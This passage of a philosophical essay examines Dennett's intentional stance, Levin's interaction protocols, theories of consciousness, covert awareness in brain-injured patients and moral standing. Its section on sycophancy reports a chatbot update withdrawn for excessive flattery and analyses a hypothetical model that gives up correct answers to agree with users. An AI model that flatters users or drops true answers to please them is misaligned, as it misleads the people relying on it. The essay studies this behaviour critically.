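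But he thinks a similar-sounding argument does count against believing what a chatbot says about itself. People constantly write about their feelings, and the model learned to continue what people write, so it would produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had any. This explanation competes with "it says so because it feels so" because both are about what caused the sentence. So Claudius's remarks about its clothes are weak evidence about Claudius, while its success or failure at ordering stock is much better evidence about what it knows and wants.

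### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The company attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sycophancy is a problem for anyone who predicts a chatbot's behavior by treating it as a knowledgeable and honest adviser. In a hypothetical test, a model answers the same 100 factual questions three times. The user gives no opinion the first time, suggests the right answer to each question the second time, and suggests a wrong answer to each the third time.

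| What the user suggests | Right answers | Predicted if it is honest and ignores her | Predicted if it always agrees with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The right answer | 93 | 90 | 100 |
| A wrong answer | 60 | 90 | 0 |

Neither prediction is good. A third description, on which the model gives way one time in three, fits all three rows. The model would then correct about 3 of the 10 answers that it gets wrong by itself, and spoil 30 of the 90 that it gets right. The figure of one in three comes from counting the answers, and nobody could have worked it out by considering what a rational agent in the model's position ought to do. Dennett's soft line allows this, and the intentional stance survives if people correct it with measurements, but much of its predictive success then comes from the measurements.

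It is also unclear what to attribute to the model. It may want to please the user, or it may treat her suggestion as evidence. Or it may have no view of her and just tend to repeat any answer that appears in the message. These explanations lead to different predictions if the user says, "My colleague thinks it's B, but I'm sure he's wrong." A model that wants to please her should avoid B. One that treats people's opinions as evidence should weigh his against hers, and one that repeats what it reads should choose B more often than if the message hadn't mentioned it. So attributing beliefs and desires is still useful here, because it helps researchers choose which experiment to run.

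The design stance suggests a different explanation. If people tend to reward replies that agree with them, and developers train a model on those rewards, it will learn to agree. Flattery should then increase when user ratings count for more in training, so developers could try giving them less weight. A user can't retrain the model, but she can withhold her opinion until it has answered. Both protocols work, which would satisfy Levin, but neither establishes whether the model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

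### Looking inside

van Dijk and colleagues would regard that last question with suspicion. They argue that when critics deny that a language model "really" understands, they are talking about states that nobody can observe, because with people and machines alike we have only behaviour to go on. This is less convincing for language models than for people. An engineer who has the model can record every number it computes, which nobody can do with a living brain. What she lacks is an interpretation of the numbers.

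Van Dijk and colleagues cite work on models that learned only from lists of moves in a board game, yet recovered the state of the board. This work is relevant to the objection that a system trained only on text can't represent anything outside that text, one of several sceptical arguments that Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer.

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues then looked for states whose contents a language model can report. They took the idea from global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a piece of information available for speech, memory and decisions by broadcasting it widely. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and in a band of middle layers they found a reportable part of the model's internal states, which they call "J-space". Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, see several close similarities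 to the human workspace. They also stress differences in anatomy and in the sense of self, and propose further tests. Whether these findings bear on experience is a separate question.

States of this kind could help an investigator interpret the flattering model's replies. Suppose the user wrongly suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. If its internal states still represent Canberra as the capital, its reply contradicts what it represents as true. If they now represent Sydney as the capital, the user's suggestion has changed those states as well as the reply. The conversation looks the same in both cases, just as Alice's call looked the same whether she wanted to win or to lose.

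A realist will say that the investigator has found out what the model believed. Van Dijk and colleagues can welcome the result too, since they say that a pragmatist has no objection in principle to finding out which patterns of activation go with which mental contents, and that scientists may need more from an attribution than everyday users do. For Levin, the result would suggest a new protocol, since an engineer who can find the state may be able to change it. The two sides would disagree only about whether "the model believed that it was Canberra" means anything more than that certain predictions and interventions will work.

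Realists and pragmatists should both want to know whether the model uses the state. An investigator may be able to read "Canberra" from a set of numbers that have no effect on the model's reply. To rule this out, she has to alter the state and see whether the model's answers change as the interpretation predicts. If they don't, she has found neither a belief, in the realist's sense, nor a tool that the pragmatist can use.

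The value of such evidence also depends on the mental concept being applied. Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" concepts, which apply to a system largely because of what it can do, from "deep" ones, which also require a particular mechanism. His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. Around 4 percent of people report having little or none, but they can still work out accurately whether one drawn object is a rotated version of another. They evidently do the task in some other way, so nobody concludes that they have images after all. Shevlin thinks belief and desire are shallow and that nausea and pain are deep. If so, a model's behaviour could be strong evidence that it believes Canberra is the capital, but no amount of talk about feeling sick would show that it is nauseous.

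## Whether the view leaves out experience

Shevlin's point about nausea concerns evidence, but feelings also raise a more basic problem for the protocol view:

1. Whether a being feels pain does not depend on whether treating it as feeling pain is useful to anyone.
2. On the protocol view, usefulness settles whether an attribution is right.
3. So the protocol view is either false of pain or has to deny that there is a fact about who feels it.

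The second premise is true of the meaning reading and the no-further-fact reading, but not of the evidence reading, on which success is only a sign that someone is in pain.

### Paralysed and awake

Dennett himself supplied one of the best cases for the first premise. In "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978), he recalls that doctors in the 1940s used curare as a general anaesthetic. Curare paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. The patients lay still, and when the drug wore off they complained that they had felt every cut. Most were very young, and the doctors did not believe them until one doctor took curare himself and told his colleagues what it was like.

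Surgeons who treated these patients as unconscious correctly predicted that they would not move during the operations. A protocol theorist could object that treating them this way did not help the patients, but that is true only because they were already in pain. The theorist could also say that it failed in the end, since the patients complained. Dennett imagines a case without complaints, in which the doctors add a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. Few people would accept this mixture as a substitute for an anaesthetic, even if it were cheaper and safer.

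### Bats, zombies and silicon chips

Thomas Nagel gave the problem its usual wording in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). A zoologist could know exactly how a bat's sonar works and still not know what it is like to find a moth with it. Nagel also imagined Martians who cannot form any idea of human experience. People know that these Martians would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing it is like to be human. Nozick's Martians, who predict stockbrokers by calculating particles, overlook a pattern that they could in principle learn to see, whereas Nagel's might know every pattern in human behaviour and still not know what it is like to be human.

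David Chalmers (1995) separates the "hard problem" of explaining experience from problems he calls easy, though they may take a century to solve. When a cook touches a hot pan, scientists can hope to explain what she and her nervous system do, including how her nerves carry the signal, why she pulls her hand away, and how she comes to say "ouch" and avoid the pan afterwards. The hard problem is to explain why she also feels pain when all this happens.

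Chalmers's argument about zombies is meant to show that no account of what she does could answer this:

1. We can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experience.
2. If we can conceive of such a world in this way, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts do not by themselves settle the facts about experience.

The commuter's zombie twin, who has no experience, would still wait for the 8.10 and complain about the rain, and every protocol that works on the commuter would work on the twin. So if zombies are possible, having experience can't consist in responding to protocols. Many philosophers deny that being able to conceive of zombies shows they are possible, because people can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. For example, someone who has never studied chemistry can conceive of water that contains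 no hydrogen.

But the argument from experience doesn't depend on zombies being possible. Someone who thinks pain is a brain state will say that the twin, having the same brain, must be in pain too. She can still insist that whether the commuter is in that state doesn't depend on whether it is useful to anyone to say so.

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, imagines surgeons replacing his brain piece by piece with silicon chips. In one version, his behaviour stays normal while his experience fades. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object, although he has gone blind. In another version, his experience stays the same but he loses control of his body, and the doctors conclude that his mind has gone. The first version is possible only if experience can fade while the brain's functions carry on as before, which is part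 of what philosophers dispute. The second doesn't depend on this, and hospitals now treat patients in roughly the position it describes.

### Restricting the view to cognition

Levin could accept all of this and reply that interaction protocols are about cognition, not experience. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he divides the study of minds by grammatical person. In the third person, observers try to recognise minds. In the second person, they try to influence and relate to them, which is where he discusses interaction protocols. In the first person, the question is how a system can have an inner perspective and care about what happens to it, which he calls perhaps the most important mystery of all.

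Levin's 2022 paper mostly keeps to the same division. Near the end, he doubts that anyone can say anything definitive from an outside perspective about consciousness itself, as distinct from its correlates. He describes his framework as compatible with several theories of consciousness, and provisionally suggests that consciousness comes in degrees and kinds and accompanies processes that use energy to pursue goals. He also suggests that a typical person is a patchwork of many consciousnesses, only one of which can usually talk, and that this one wrongly believes it is the sole owner of the body. In his view, even particles may not be entirely without consciousness.

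Levin admits that many people will find these conclusions unpalatable, but he sees no rigorous way to show that any rival is better. In *A Landscape of Consciousness*, Kuhn (2024) set out to collect every distinct contemporary theory that meets a minimal standard of rationality, and he also declined to judge which is true.

The restriction is reasonable because Levin's tests compare how much prediction and control each method gives, and a being's feelings might make no difference to either. But he doesn't keep to it. If consciousness accompanies the pursuit of goals, whether a cell is conscious depends on whether it has goals. Elsewhere in the same paper, Levin defines properties like having goals by how much recognizing them benefits science. Together, these claims make the cell's experience depend on what benefits science, which the restriction was meant to prevent. He can avoid this only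 by treating the cell's goals as real.

A similar slide occurs in his work with the neuroscientist Nicolas Rouleau. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) say that they are not addressing the hard problem. But they suggest it may be scientifically valuable to assume that there is something it is like to be many systems, namely those that people predict and control best by taking their "inner perspective" seriously. Taking a system's inner perspective seriously can mean working out what information it has, or it can mean considering what it feels. Suppose a householder has mounted a thermostat just above a radiator. To predict what the thermostat will do, she has to consider the temperature where it is mounted, which may be 22 degrees, and not the temperature of the room, which may be 17. She has then worked out what information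 the thermostat has, but has learned nothing about whether it feels warm.

Levin's case for degrees of consciousness also has a gap. He argues that bodies develop gradually, so anyone who believes that consciousness appears suddenly should say which small bodily change produces it. But a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. As a room warms smoothly from 20 to 22 degrees, the thermostat turns the heat off at 21. Levin accepts that researchers may discover such sharp transitions, but he starts by assuming continuity. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a claim about how experience is distributed, so he is no longer leaving experience aside.

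### A conscious liver

Levin has since gone further. According to the notes to *My talk on consciousness at the Science of Consciousness 2023*, he introduced the talk by saying that he had no new theory of consciousness and was not trying to rule any out, but he gave reasons to suspect consciousness in parts of the body other than the brain. In *Brains and Where Else?* (2026), Rouleau and Levin then examined the leading theories one by one to find which features of each single out brains. They found that the functions most theories describe also occur elsewhere, and that theorists concentrate on brains largely out of convention.

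*Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, agrees that people should be open to consciousness outside brains, but objects that Rouleau and Levin extend it even to the liver. Rouleau and Levin acknowledge that this is a type of panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere or nearly so. Their finding also supports the less startling conclusion that a theory implying livers are conscious may have left out something that brains have and livers lack. If a theory describes only how the brain moves information around, it may have identified a condition that is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

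Levin argues in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* that people should take consciousness in other organs seriously for the same reasons they attribute it to one another. Nobody feels their liver being conscious, but nobody feels other people being conscious either. This is a fair answer to anyone who cites the lack of such a feeling as evidence that the liver isn't conscious. But it provides no evidence that the liver is conscious, whereas the usual evidence for other people's consciousness includes what they say and how closely their brains resemble one's own.

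In the same piece, Levin says he makes no strong claims about consciousness because it does not yet have much effect on his experiments. He then says that consciousness "goes all the way down" and has effects, and proposes that it is "the view from the Platonic space into the physical world". His argument starts from mathematics. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 2*, he uses facts about prime numbers to explain why some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years. Altering the constants of physics would not change those facts, so he concludes that something non-physical affects the physical world. He then supposes that the same non-physical space also contains active patterns, which are minds, and that bodies are the interfaces through which they appear. In his view, consciousness is how the world looks to one of these patterns.

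The number 13 may help to explain when cicadas emerge, but it has no point of view. Levin needs a further argument that some patterns do, and the comparison with mathematics does not provide one. His claim that the patterns have effects is also hard to assess. One of his tests for a cause is that changing it would have changed the effect, and nobody can change a prime number to test this.

This is a claim about what consciousness is, and it makes Levin a realist about experience. He is also a realist in the conversation with McShea and Babcock, where he worries about creating beings that "matter to themselves", which a being can do without being useful to anyone else.

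Levin's general defence of pragmatism also relies on experience. When Lex Fridman asks whether the Platonic space is real or just an effective model, Levin answers that any picture of the world is at most a good model for predicting one's future experiences. On this account, a forecast of rain succeeds if the forecaster later experiences getting wet. But if her having that experience were only a matter of another model succeeding, that model would have to predict further experiences, and so on without end. A pragmatist who measures success by experience therefore has to take at least some experiences as given.

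### Reports as data

Dennett applies his approach to experience too. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he recommends *heterophenomenology*, the study of how things seem to someone else. The researcher records what a person says and does, and interprets the sounds she makes as statements of what she believes. He treats her as the authority on how things seem to her, but remains neutral about whether things are as they seem. He then tries to explain why she believes what she does. Dennett compares him to an anthropologist who describes in detail the forest god that a tribe believes in, without believing in the god or calling the tribe liars.

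One of his examples is an illusion of movement. Experimenters light a red spot for 150 milliseconds, wait 50 milliseconds, and then light a green spot a short distance away. People report that a single spot moved across and turned from red to green about halfway. Their brains can't have produced the halfway change until after the green spot appeared, because nothing before then indicated which colour was coming. That leaves two stories about what they experienced:

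- They consciously saw a red spot and then a green one, with no movement, and their brains immediately rewrote the memory.
- Their brains delayed the experience and added the movement before they became conscious of anything.

Both stories predict the same reports, and Dennett argues that they also match on everything that matters in the brain. He concludes that no further fact about experience makes one true and the other false. This is plausible here because the stories differ over only a fraction of a second. It does not follow that there is no fact about whether the children under curare were in pain.

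Dennett made a broader attack in "Quining Qualia" (1988). Philosophers use the word *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee. They have traditionally held that qualia are private, do not depend on anything else, and cannot be fully described, and that each person knows her own directly. Dennett imagines two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy the coffee they have tasted for years. Chase says it tastes the same as ever but he has stopped liking the taste. Sanborn says his taste buds have changed, so it no longer tastes the same. Either could be wrong about himself, and neither can find out just by paying attention to his next mouthful. Dennett argues that if people knew the quality of a taste directly, Chase and Sanborn should be able to tell.

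The example shows that people can be wrong about how a taste compares with one from years ago. A defender of qualia can blame memory for this and say that each taster knows how the coffee tastes now. Dennett replies that such knowledge amounts to little if it can't support any comparison. He has a strong case against the traditional list of properties, but it is less clear that nothing is left once philosophers give up the list.

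The philosopher Philip Goff thinks Dennett is at least consistent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Philip Goff*, Goff says many people believe that science only has to account for what everyone can observe, and also believe in feelings, without noticing that feelings are a further datum. Dennett avoids this inconsistency by counting only reports of feelings as data, while Goff counts the feelings too.

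### Is experience an illusion?

*Illusionism* is the view that experience, in the sense of a private inner quality, seems to exist but does not. Keith Frankish named and defended it in 2016. Illusionists replace the hard problem with the problem of explaining why people are so sure they have such qualities. Dennett accepted the label and often compared consciousness to the "user illusion" of a computer desktop. Dragging a picture of a folder to a picture of a bin works very well, although the machine contains no folder or bin. *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* quotes the suggestion that such benign illusions can help us imagine how the brain creates consciousness.

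*Illusionism Big and Small* gives an argument that even people who believe in feelings have to answer. Suppose that the neurons of a man called Bob produce a conscious feeling, which in turn affects his brain. Bob can say that he has the feeling only because his brain contains information describing it. Brains simplify everything else they describe, so they probably simplify this too. What Bob has is therefore likely to differ from what he is certain he has. This is a good reason to distrust people's theories about their feelings, but the argument assumes that the feeling exists, so it can't show that there isn't one.

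In "The Consciousness Deniers" (2018), Galen Strawson calls the denial of consciousness "the silliest claim ever made". He argues that an illusion requires a difference between how things seem and how they are, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. He thinks experience allows no such difference, so someone who seems to herself to be in agony is in agony.

Dennett replied that he had never denied consciousness, only that it is what most people take it to be. Illusionists can add that "seems" has two meanings. It can describe a feeling, as Strawson intends, or it can mean that a person is strongly inclined to judge that something is so. In the second sense, it can seem to a person that she has a private inner quality because her brain represents her as having one, even if no such quality exists.

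That answer is coherent, but hard to accept. Someone with a burnt hand may grant that she has false beliefs about the nature of her pain. It is much harder for her to grant that she only judges that it hurts and feels nothing. Strawson's charge is therefore strong against anyone who says that nothing feels like anything, and much weaker against someone who says only that feelings lack the special properties traditionally attributed to them. Illusionists do not always make clear which of these they mean.

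Neither version gives much support to the protocol view. An illusionist thinks that a person in pain is in a complicated state that grips her attention, makes her desperate for it to stop and leads her to judge that it has an awful inner quality. Whether she is in that state is a fact about her brain and doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it useful to say so. The children under curare were in that state while the surgeons worked. Illusionists therefore reject one theory of what pain is, but can accept the first premise of the argument from experience.

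### Protocols as evidence

The remaining reply is to accept the first premise and give up the claim that usefulness settles anything. Protocols are then a way to find out about experience rather than what experience consists of. Much of what Rouleau and Levin write fits this reply. They describe mental states as private, and point out that researchers who test an animal's attention measure its behaviour and infer the attention. They conclude that nobody can currently measure sentience directly, in people or in anything else.

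The reply needs one amendment, because a protocol's success can't be the only evidence of experience. Someone with toothache knows that it hurts without trying a protocol on herself. She can also check protocols against her own case. She knows that she winces when it hurts, so she can take another person's wince as a sign of pain. The inference gets weaker as the other system becomes less like her, so it supports attributing pain to a dog more strongly than to a liver. Whether anyone can ever assess first-person experience in radically unfamiliar systems is an open issue for Levin's framework, according to Closer To Truth.

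Levin proposes expanding heterophenomenology to get better evidence. A scientist could connect electrodes in another person's brain to a device that stimulates her senses, so that his brain activity becomes part of what she perceives. In animals, experimenters can go further and fuse parts of two brains in the embryo. Levin infers that studying a mind from outside and being that mind differ only in degree. But the scientist might feel only a tingle when the other person is in agony, and she would have no way to know how well her experience matched his. Levin says that full fusion creates a new, composite self instead of letting one self observe another, so she would not find out what it was like to be him before the operation. The proposal also makes sense only if there was already something it was like to be him.

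### Patients who answer a scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe brain injury. People in this state may open their eyes, but they show no sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how the researchers scanned her with fMRI, which measures blood flow in the brain, while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain activity after each request resembled that of healthy volunteers.

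Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, investigated how common such patients are. They pooled data on 353 adults with disorders of consciousness, collected at six centres in several countries between 2006 and 2023. Trained staff first examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days of that examination, researchers used fMRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both to test whether the patient could follow commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". The bedside examiners did not know the results of these tests.

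Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) responded on fMRI or EEG. About half of these 60 could do things such as follow a moving object with their eyes, which doctors already count as a sign of awareness. The published percentages imply that the other 28 or so came from roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, about one in five. The 60 patients who responded were younger than the rest (median age 30.5 against 45.3) and more often had injuries from physical trauma (65 percent against 38).

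The tests also missed many people. Of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly, only 43 (38 percent) responded on fMRI or EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the scanner tasks are harder, since a patient has to remember the instruction and keep imagining for minutes. In earlier tests, the methods detected 70 to 100 percent of healthy volunteers.

A rough estimate from these figures is that 126 of the 241 could really follow the commands. This assumes that the tests detect hidden command-following as often as they detect the visible kind, and that they wrongly report a response in 10 percent of patients who can't follow commands. The 126 would then produce about 48 positive results and the other 115 about 12, which makes 60.

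| False positives among patients who can't follow commands | Patients of the 241 who really can |
|---|---|
| None | 156 |
| 5 percent | 144 |
| 10 percent | 126 |
| 20 percent | 64 |
| 25 percent | About none |

So much depends on how often the tests are wrong. Bodien and colleagues chose strict statistical standards to keep false positives rare, although this meant missing more patients. But the centres used different tasks and methods, and the share of patients with hidden responses ranged from 2 percent at one centre to 45 percent at another. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* checked EEG methods more directly, by running published analyses on recordings from patients who had received no command and counting how often each analysis still reported a response.

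A test can give a false positive only if there is a fact for it to get wrong. A protocol theorist could say that a result is wrong when other protocols don't confirm it. But fMRI and EEG hardly agreed, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there is no fact beyond the success of protocols, a patient who responds on only one test has no definite ability that either test could miss. Bodien and colleagues suggest, more sensibly, that awareness may fluctuate between tests and that the two techniques may measure different things.

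Treating the tests as evidence makes sense of all this. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her patient can follow commands, and the test comes back positive for 38 percent of patients who can and 5 percent of those who can't. A positive result raises the probability to 88 percent. A negative result lowers it only to 39 percent, so she should not conclude that the patient is unconscious.

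Following a command differs from feeling something, and the experts' choice of words conceals the difference. Bodien and colleagues call the condition "cognitive motor dissociation", which refers only to a gap between thinking and moving. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, a survey of 96 experts, the panel preferred "covert awareness". Inferring awareness from this dissociation is reasonable for human beings, because healthy people who imagine tennis on request are awake and aware of doing so. But the inference leaves open what else the patient feels, since imagining tennis doesn't show whether she is in pain. *Can she hear me?* discusses experience and suffering in these patients.

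A theorist who restricts the protocol view to cognition can say that the patient understands instructions, but cannot address her doctor's question about pain. Dennett's method does better, because a brain signal can serve as a report. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others asked one patient to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking around for "no", and he answered several simple questions correctly. Researchers could in principle ask such a patient whether anything hurts, and treat the answer as they would speech.

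### A patient whom no protocol reaches

A pragmatist can accept the scanner as a new protocol. The woman whom Owen and colleagues tested had seemed unreachable only because doctors had been using the wrong tools. But she had been lying there for five months, and if she was aware the day before the scan, her awareness did not consist in the success of a protocol that nobody had yet tried on her. The pragmatist will say that the protocol *would* have succeeded, which is surely right, but it would have succeeded because of the state she was in.

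A patient could have experiences that no existing test would detect. Among the 112 patients who visibly responded, 69 showed no response on fMRI or EEG. Suppose one of them squeezes a nurse's hand whenever the nurse asks, until a doctor gives her curare, which paralyses her for an hour. Nothing about curare suggests that she stops feeling, but she can no longer squeeze, and the scanner still detects nothing. If the doctor also gives her Dennett's memory-erasing drug, she will have nothing to report afterwards. No existing protocol can then detect whether she is conscious during that hour, and none will ever reveal what it was like.

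The protocol theorist has two ways to respond. He can say there is no fact about whether the patient was in pain during that hour, which is very hard to believe, given that she could have told the nurse a minute earlier. Or he can appeal to an ideal protocol that future scientists might invent, but then he has to say what would make it ideal. If it is ideal because it would detect pain whenever pain is present, then the patient's pain explains why the protocol succeeds, so her pain can't consist in that success.

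Similar doubts apply to general anaesthesia, which Levin describes as the one major functional tool for studying consciousness itself. He finds it remarkable that all the cells stay healthy while the larger self disappears and later returns. Doctors infer that it has disappeared partly because patients don't move or remember anything, but curare combined with a memory-erasing drug would have the same effects. The evidence that real anaesthetics remove experience is stronger, because they disrupt the brain activity that normally accompanies it, and curare does not. Someone who treats the success of protocols as evidence about pain can explain why this difference matters, but someone who thinks pain consists in that success has no reason to prefer the anaesthetic, as long as the patient lies still and never complains.

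### Dissolving, postponing and answering

People can dissolve a question, postpone it or answer it. Someone who asks where a candle's flame goes when it is blown out wrongly assumes that a flame is an object, and explaining this mistake dissolves the question. Whether Mars ever had life is a good question, but scientists have to postpone it until they have better evidence. Physicists have answered the question of why the sky is blue. Writers on experience do all three, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

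| Author | What they do with the question |
|---|---|
| Dennett | Dissolves the hard problem, but treats ordinary questions about who is in pain as real |
| Nagel | Postpones it until people have concepts that can connect experience with physical facts |
| Searle | Answers in outline that brains cause experience, and postpones how |
| Chalmers | Proposes an answer, that experience is a basic feature of the world with laws of its own |
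| Levin in 2022, and Rouleau and Levin in 2023 | Postpone it, and study behaviour meanwhile |
| Levin in his recent statements | Answers that consciousness is a pattern's view of the physical world |
| Bodien and colleagues | Answer a narrower question, about which patients can follow commands |

A protocol theorist who says there is nothing to know about pain beyond which protocols succeed is claiming to dissolve the question of whether there is anything more to know. To do that, the theorist has to show what mistake the question rests on. Dennett tries to show this with his coffee tasters and coloured spots, and illusionists try to explain why the mistake is so tempting. The usefulness of protocols doesn't show that there is a mistake, since they would be just as useful if the question were a good one.

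Levin's recent answer has a different weakness. He told Fridman that in about 20 years researchers will either have mapped the space of patterns, so that they can say which kinds of body produce which kinds of behaviour, or have found it too jumbled to map. That would fairly test whether the patterns have a structure. But the map would record which systems habituate to a stimulus or can delay gratification, and a zombie could do both. Even a complete map would not show whether any of the patterns has a view of the world, which is the part of the proposal that concerns consciousness.

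## What a useful stance implies for moral treatment

People usually ask whether a being can feel because they have to decide how to treat it. Knowing that a stance or protocol is useful does not settle this, since it may be useful to one party and terrible for another. Suppose a farmer's dog has started to chase sheep. He could choose how to deal with it by any of three standards:

- **Prediction:** which view of the dog best forecasts what it will do? He does well to assume that it wants to chase sheep and notices when he isn't looking.
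- **Control:** which method changes its behaviour for the least effort?
- **What it is owed:** how should he treat the dog for its own sake?

The figures below are invented.

| Method | Walks in 100 without a chase | Hours of training | Walks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frighten the dog with a shock collar | 95 | 2 | 47.5 |
| Reward it for ignoring sheep | 90 | 40 | 2.25 |

Fear is about 21 times as efficient, so it is the better method by the test Levin uses for his scale of persuadability. If frightened dogs bite, fear is a poor method of control too, but even if this dog never bites, the farmer has a reason not to terrify it that doesn't depend on how well terror works. He could include the dog's fear in the table as a disadvantage, but he would first have to decide how many hours of his own time should count as much as an hour of the dog's terror, and he can't learn that from an experiment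 on obedience.

Predicting the dog's behavior well doesn't protect it from harm either. The shock collar works only because the farmer is right that the dog fears shocks, just as a blackmailer has to know what his victim fears.

Levin ends his Noema essay by mentioning a moral responsibility to get these matters right, but the aims he gives for testing protocols do not include determining what a system is owed.

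### Resentment and management

Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) describes two attitudes that people can take towards one another. Someone who takes the *participant attitude* to a person is open to feeling resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt towards him. These feelings all respond to the goodwill or ill will that people show. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent it much more if he meant it.

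Someone who takes the *objective attitude* toward another person sees him as a case for treatment, "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". She can fight or negotiate with him, but she can't quarrel with him and can only pretend to reason with him.

Excuses affect these attitudes in different ways. "He was pushed" shows that resentment is out of place on this occasion, but people could still resent him on others. Someone who says "He's only a child" invites people to suspend resentment towards him more generally. People can also take the objective attitude to an ordinary adult, perhaps to escape the strain of being involved with him, but Strawson thinks they can't keep it up for long.

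A person can take the objective attitude even at the top of Levin's scale, where people use arguments. A car salesman may argue with a customer only because arguments sell cars. Arguing is then an efficient way to manage her, since nothing she says could persuade him that she doesn't need a car. To take the participant attitude, he would have to treat her replies as possible reasons to change his mind, and her anger as something he might deserve. Levin's remark about being changed by a system comes closer to this attitude than his scale does.

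Strawson was concerned with determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything people do. He argued that believing it would not make people give up the participant attitude, and that if they could choose whether to give it up, they should weigh what human life would gain and lose. This pragmatic standard applies to a whole practice, so the farmer can't use it to work out what he owes his dog.

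The participant attitude is a poor guide to whether a being can suffer. Strawson's contrast between it and the objective attitude helps to show whom people can blame, but a being that nobody can blame may still suffer. A vet doesn't resent a dog for biting her, but she gives it an anaesthetic before she stitches its leg. Strawson says that people take the objective attitude towards young children, among others, and that this attitude can involve pity and even some kinds of love.

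### Dennett's conditions of personhood

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett connects the intentional stance with morality. He distinguishes a metaphysical notion of a person, roughly an intelligent, conscious and feeling agent, from a moral notion, an agent who is accountable and has rights and responsibilities. He then proposes six necessary conditions:

1. The being is rational.
2. People can attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
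3. Whether it counts as a person depends partly on a stance that others take towards it.
4. It can take a similar stance in return.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett explains as a kind of self-consciousness.

The first three conditions depend on one another, and each of the rest depends on those before it. To meet the fourth, a being must have beliefs or desires about other beliefs and desires. Dennett discusses a dog that wanted her master's chair. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe she wanted to go out, but she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door. Dennett thinks a new trick, such as growling at the window as if someone were outside, would have been better evidence.

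The fifth and sixth conditions explain why persons are responsible for what they do. If someone knows what she is doing and can give reasons for it, others can argue her out of it. She can also argue with herself. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes can reason with, threaten and bribe herself, much as she would a friend.

The third condition is the troubling one, because Dennett writes that treating something as a person is "somehow and to some extent constitutive" of its being one. Taken literally, this implies that people could stop someone from being a person by refusing to treat him as one. But what matters for Dennett is whether the intentional stance works, and refusing to take it doesn't change that. A slave owner who gives orders, threatens punishment and listens for lies relies on the slave's grasp of language and reasons. He takes the intentional stance successfully,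 even if he refuses to call the slave a person.

His conduct also shows that recognising someone as a person is different from treating him well. Dennett himself rejects the idea that treating someone as a person always means treating him morally. He cites one philosopher's remark that extreme hostility is compatible with treating someone as a person, and another's that a murderer treats his victim as a person in a way that some people guilty of manslaughter do not.

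Dennett treats personhood as an ideal that human beings only approximate, and he thinks any cutoff would be arbitrary. He thinks the concept fails when people need it most, because evidence that a man freely and knowingly did something terrible is also evidence that he falls short of the ideal, and so a reason to doubt that he is a person. This makes it hard to assign blame. Using this ideal to decide whom to protect would be alarming, because infants and dogs fail several of its conditions, but Dennett doesn't say that only persons can be wronged. When he discussed the children who had surgery under curare, he didn't ask whether they could give reasons for their actions.

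### Standing that grows from relations

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel go further than Dennett. On their *relational view*, a being's moral standing, its claim to moral consideration, comes from how others relate to it rather than from what it is like inside. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) criticize traditional theories for relying on properties such as rationality, sentience and species membership.

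In *Do zombie robots have rights?*, Coeckelbergh raises two problems for such theories. The first is consistency, which he compares to a familiar argument about animals. If standing requires rationality, some human beings lack standing, and if it requires only sentience, many animals have it. The second is that nobody can be certain that another being has the mental states a theory requires. *Towards a social-relational approach* therefore drops the demand for certain knowledge of a robot's real features and starts instead from those features as people experience them, within a particular relation and the society around it.

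Supporters of the relational view also say that it describes moral life more accurately. Coeckelbergh (2014), in *The moral standing of machines*, says that it can explain how people act towards machines, including the gap between what they think about a machine and how they experience it. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and promotions to their Packbot robots, and some risked their lives to protect them, although they knew the robots couldn't suffer. Relations do create obligations between people, since a father owes his daughter things he doesn't owe her classmates.

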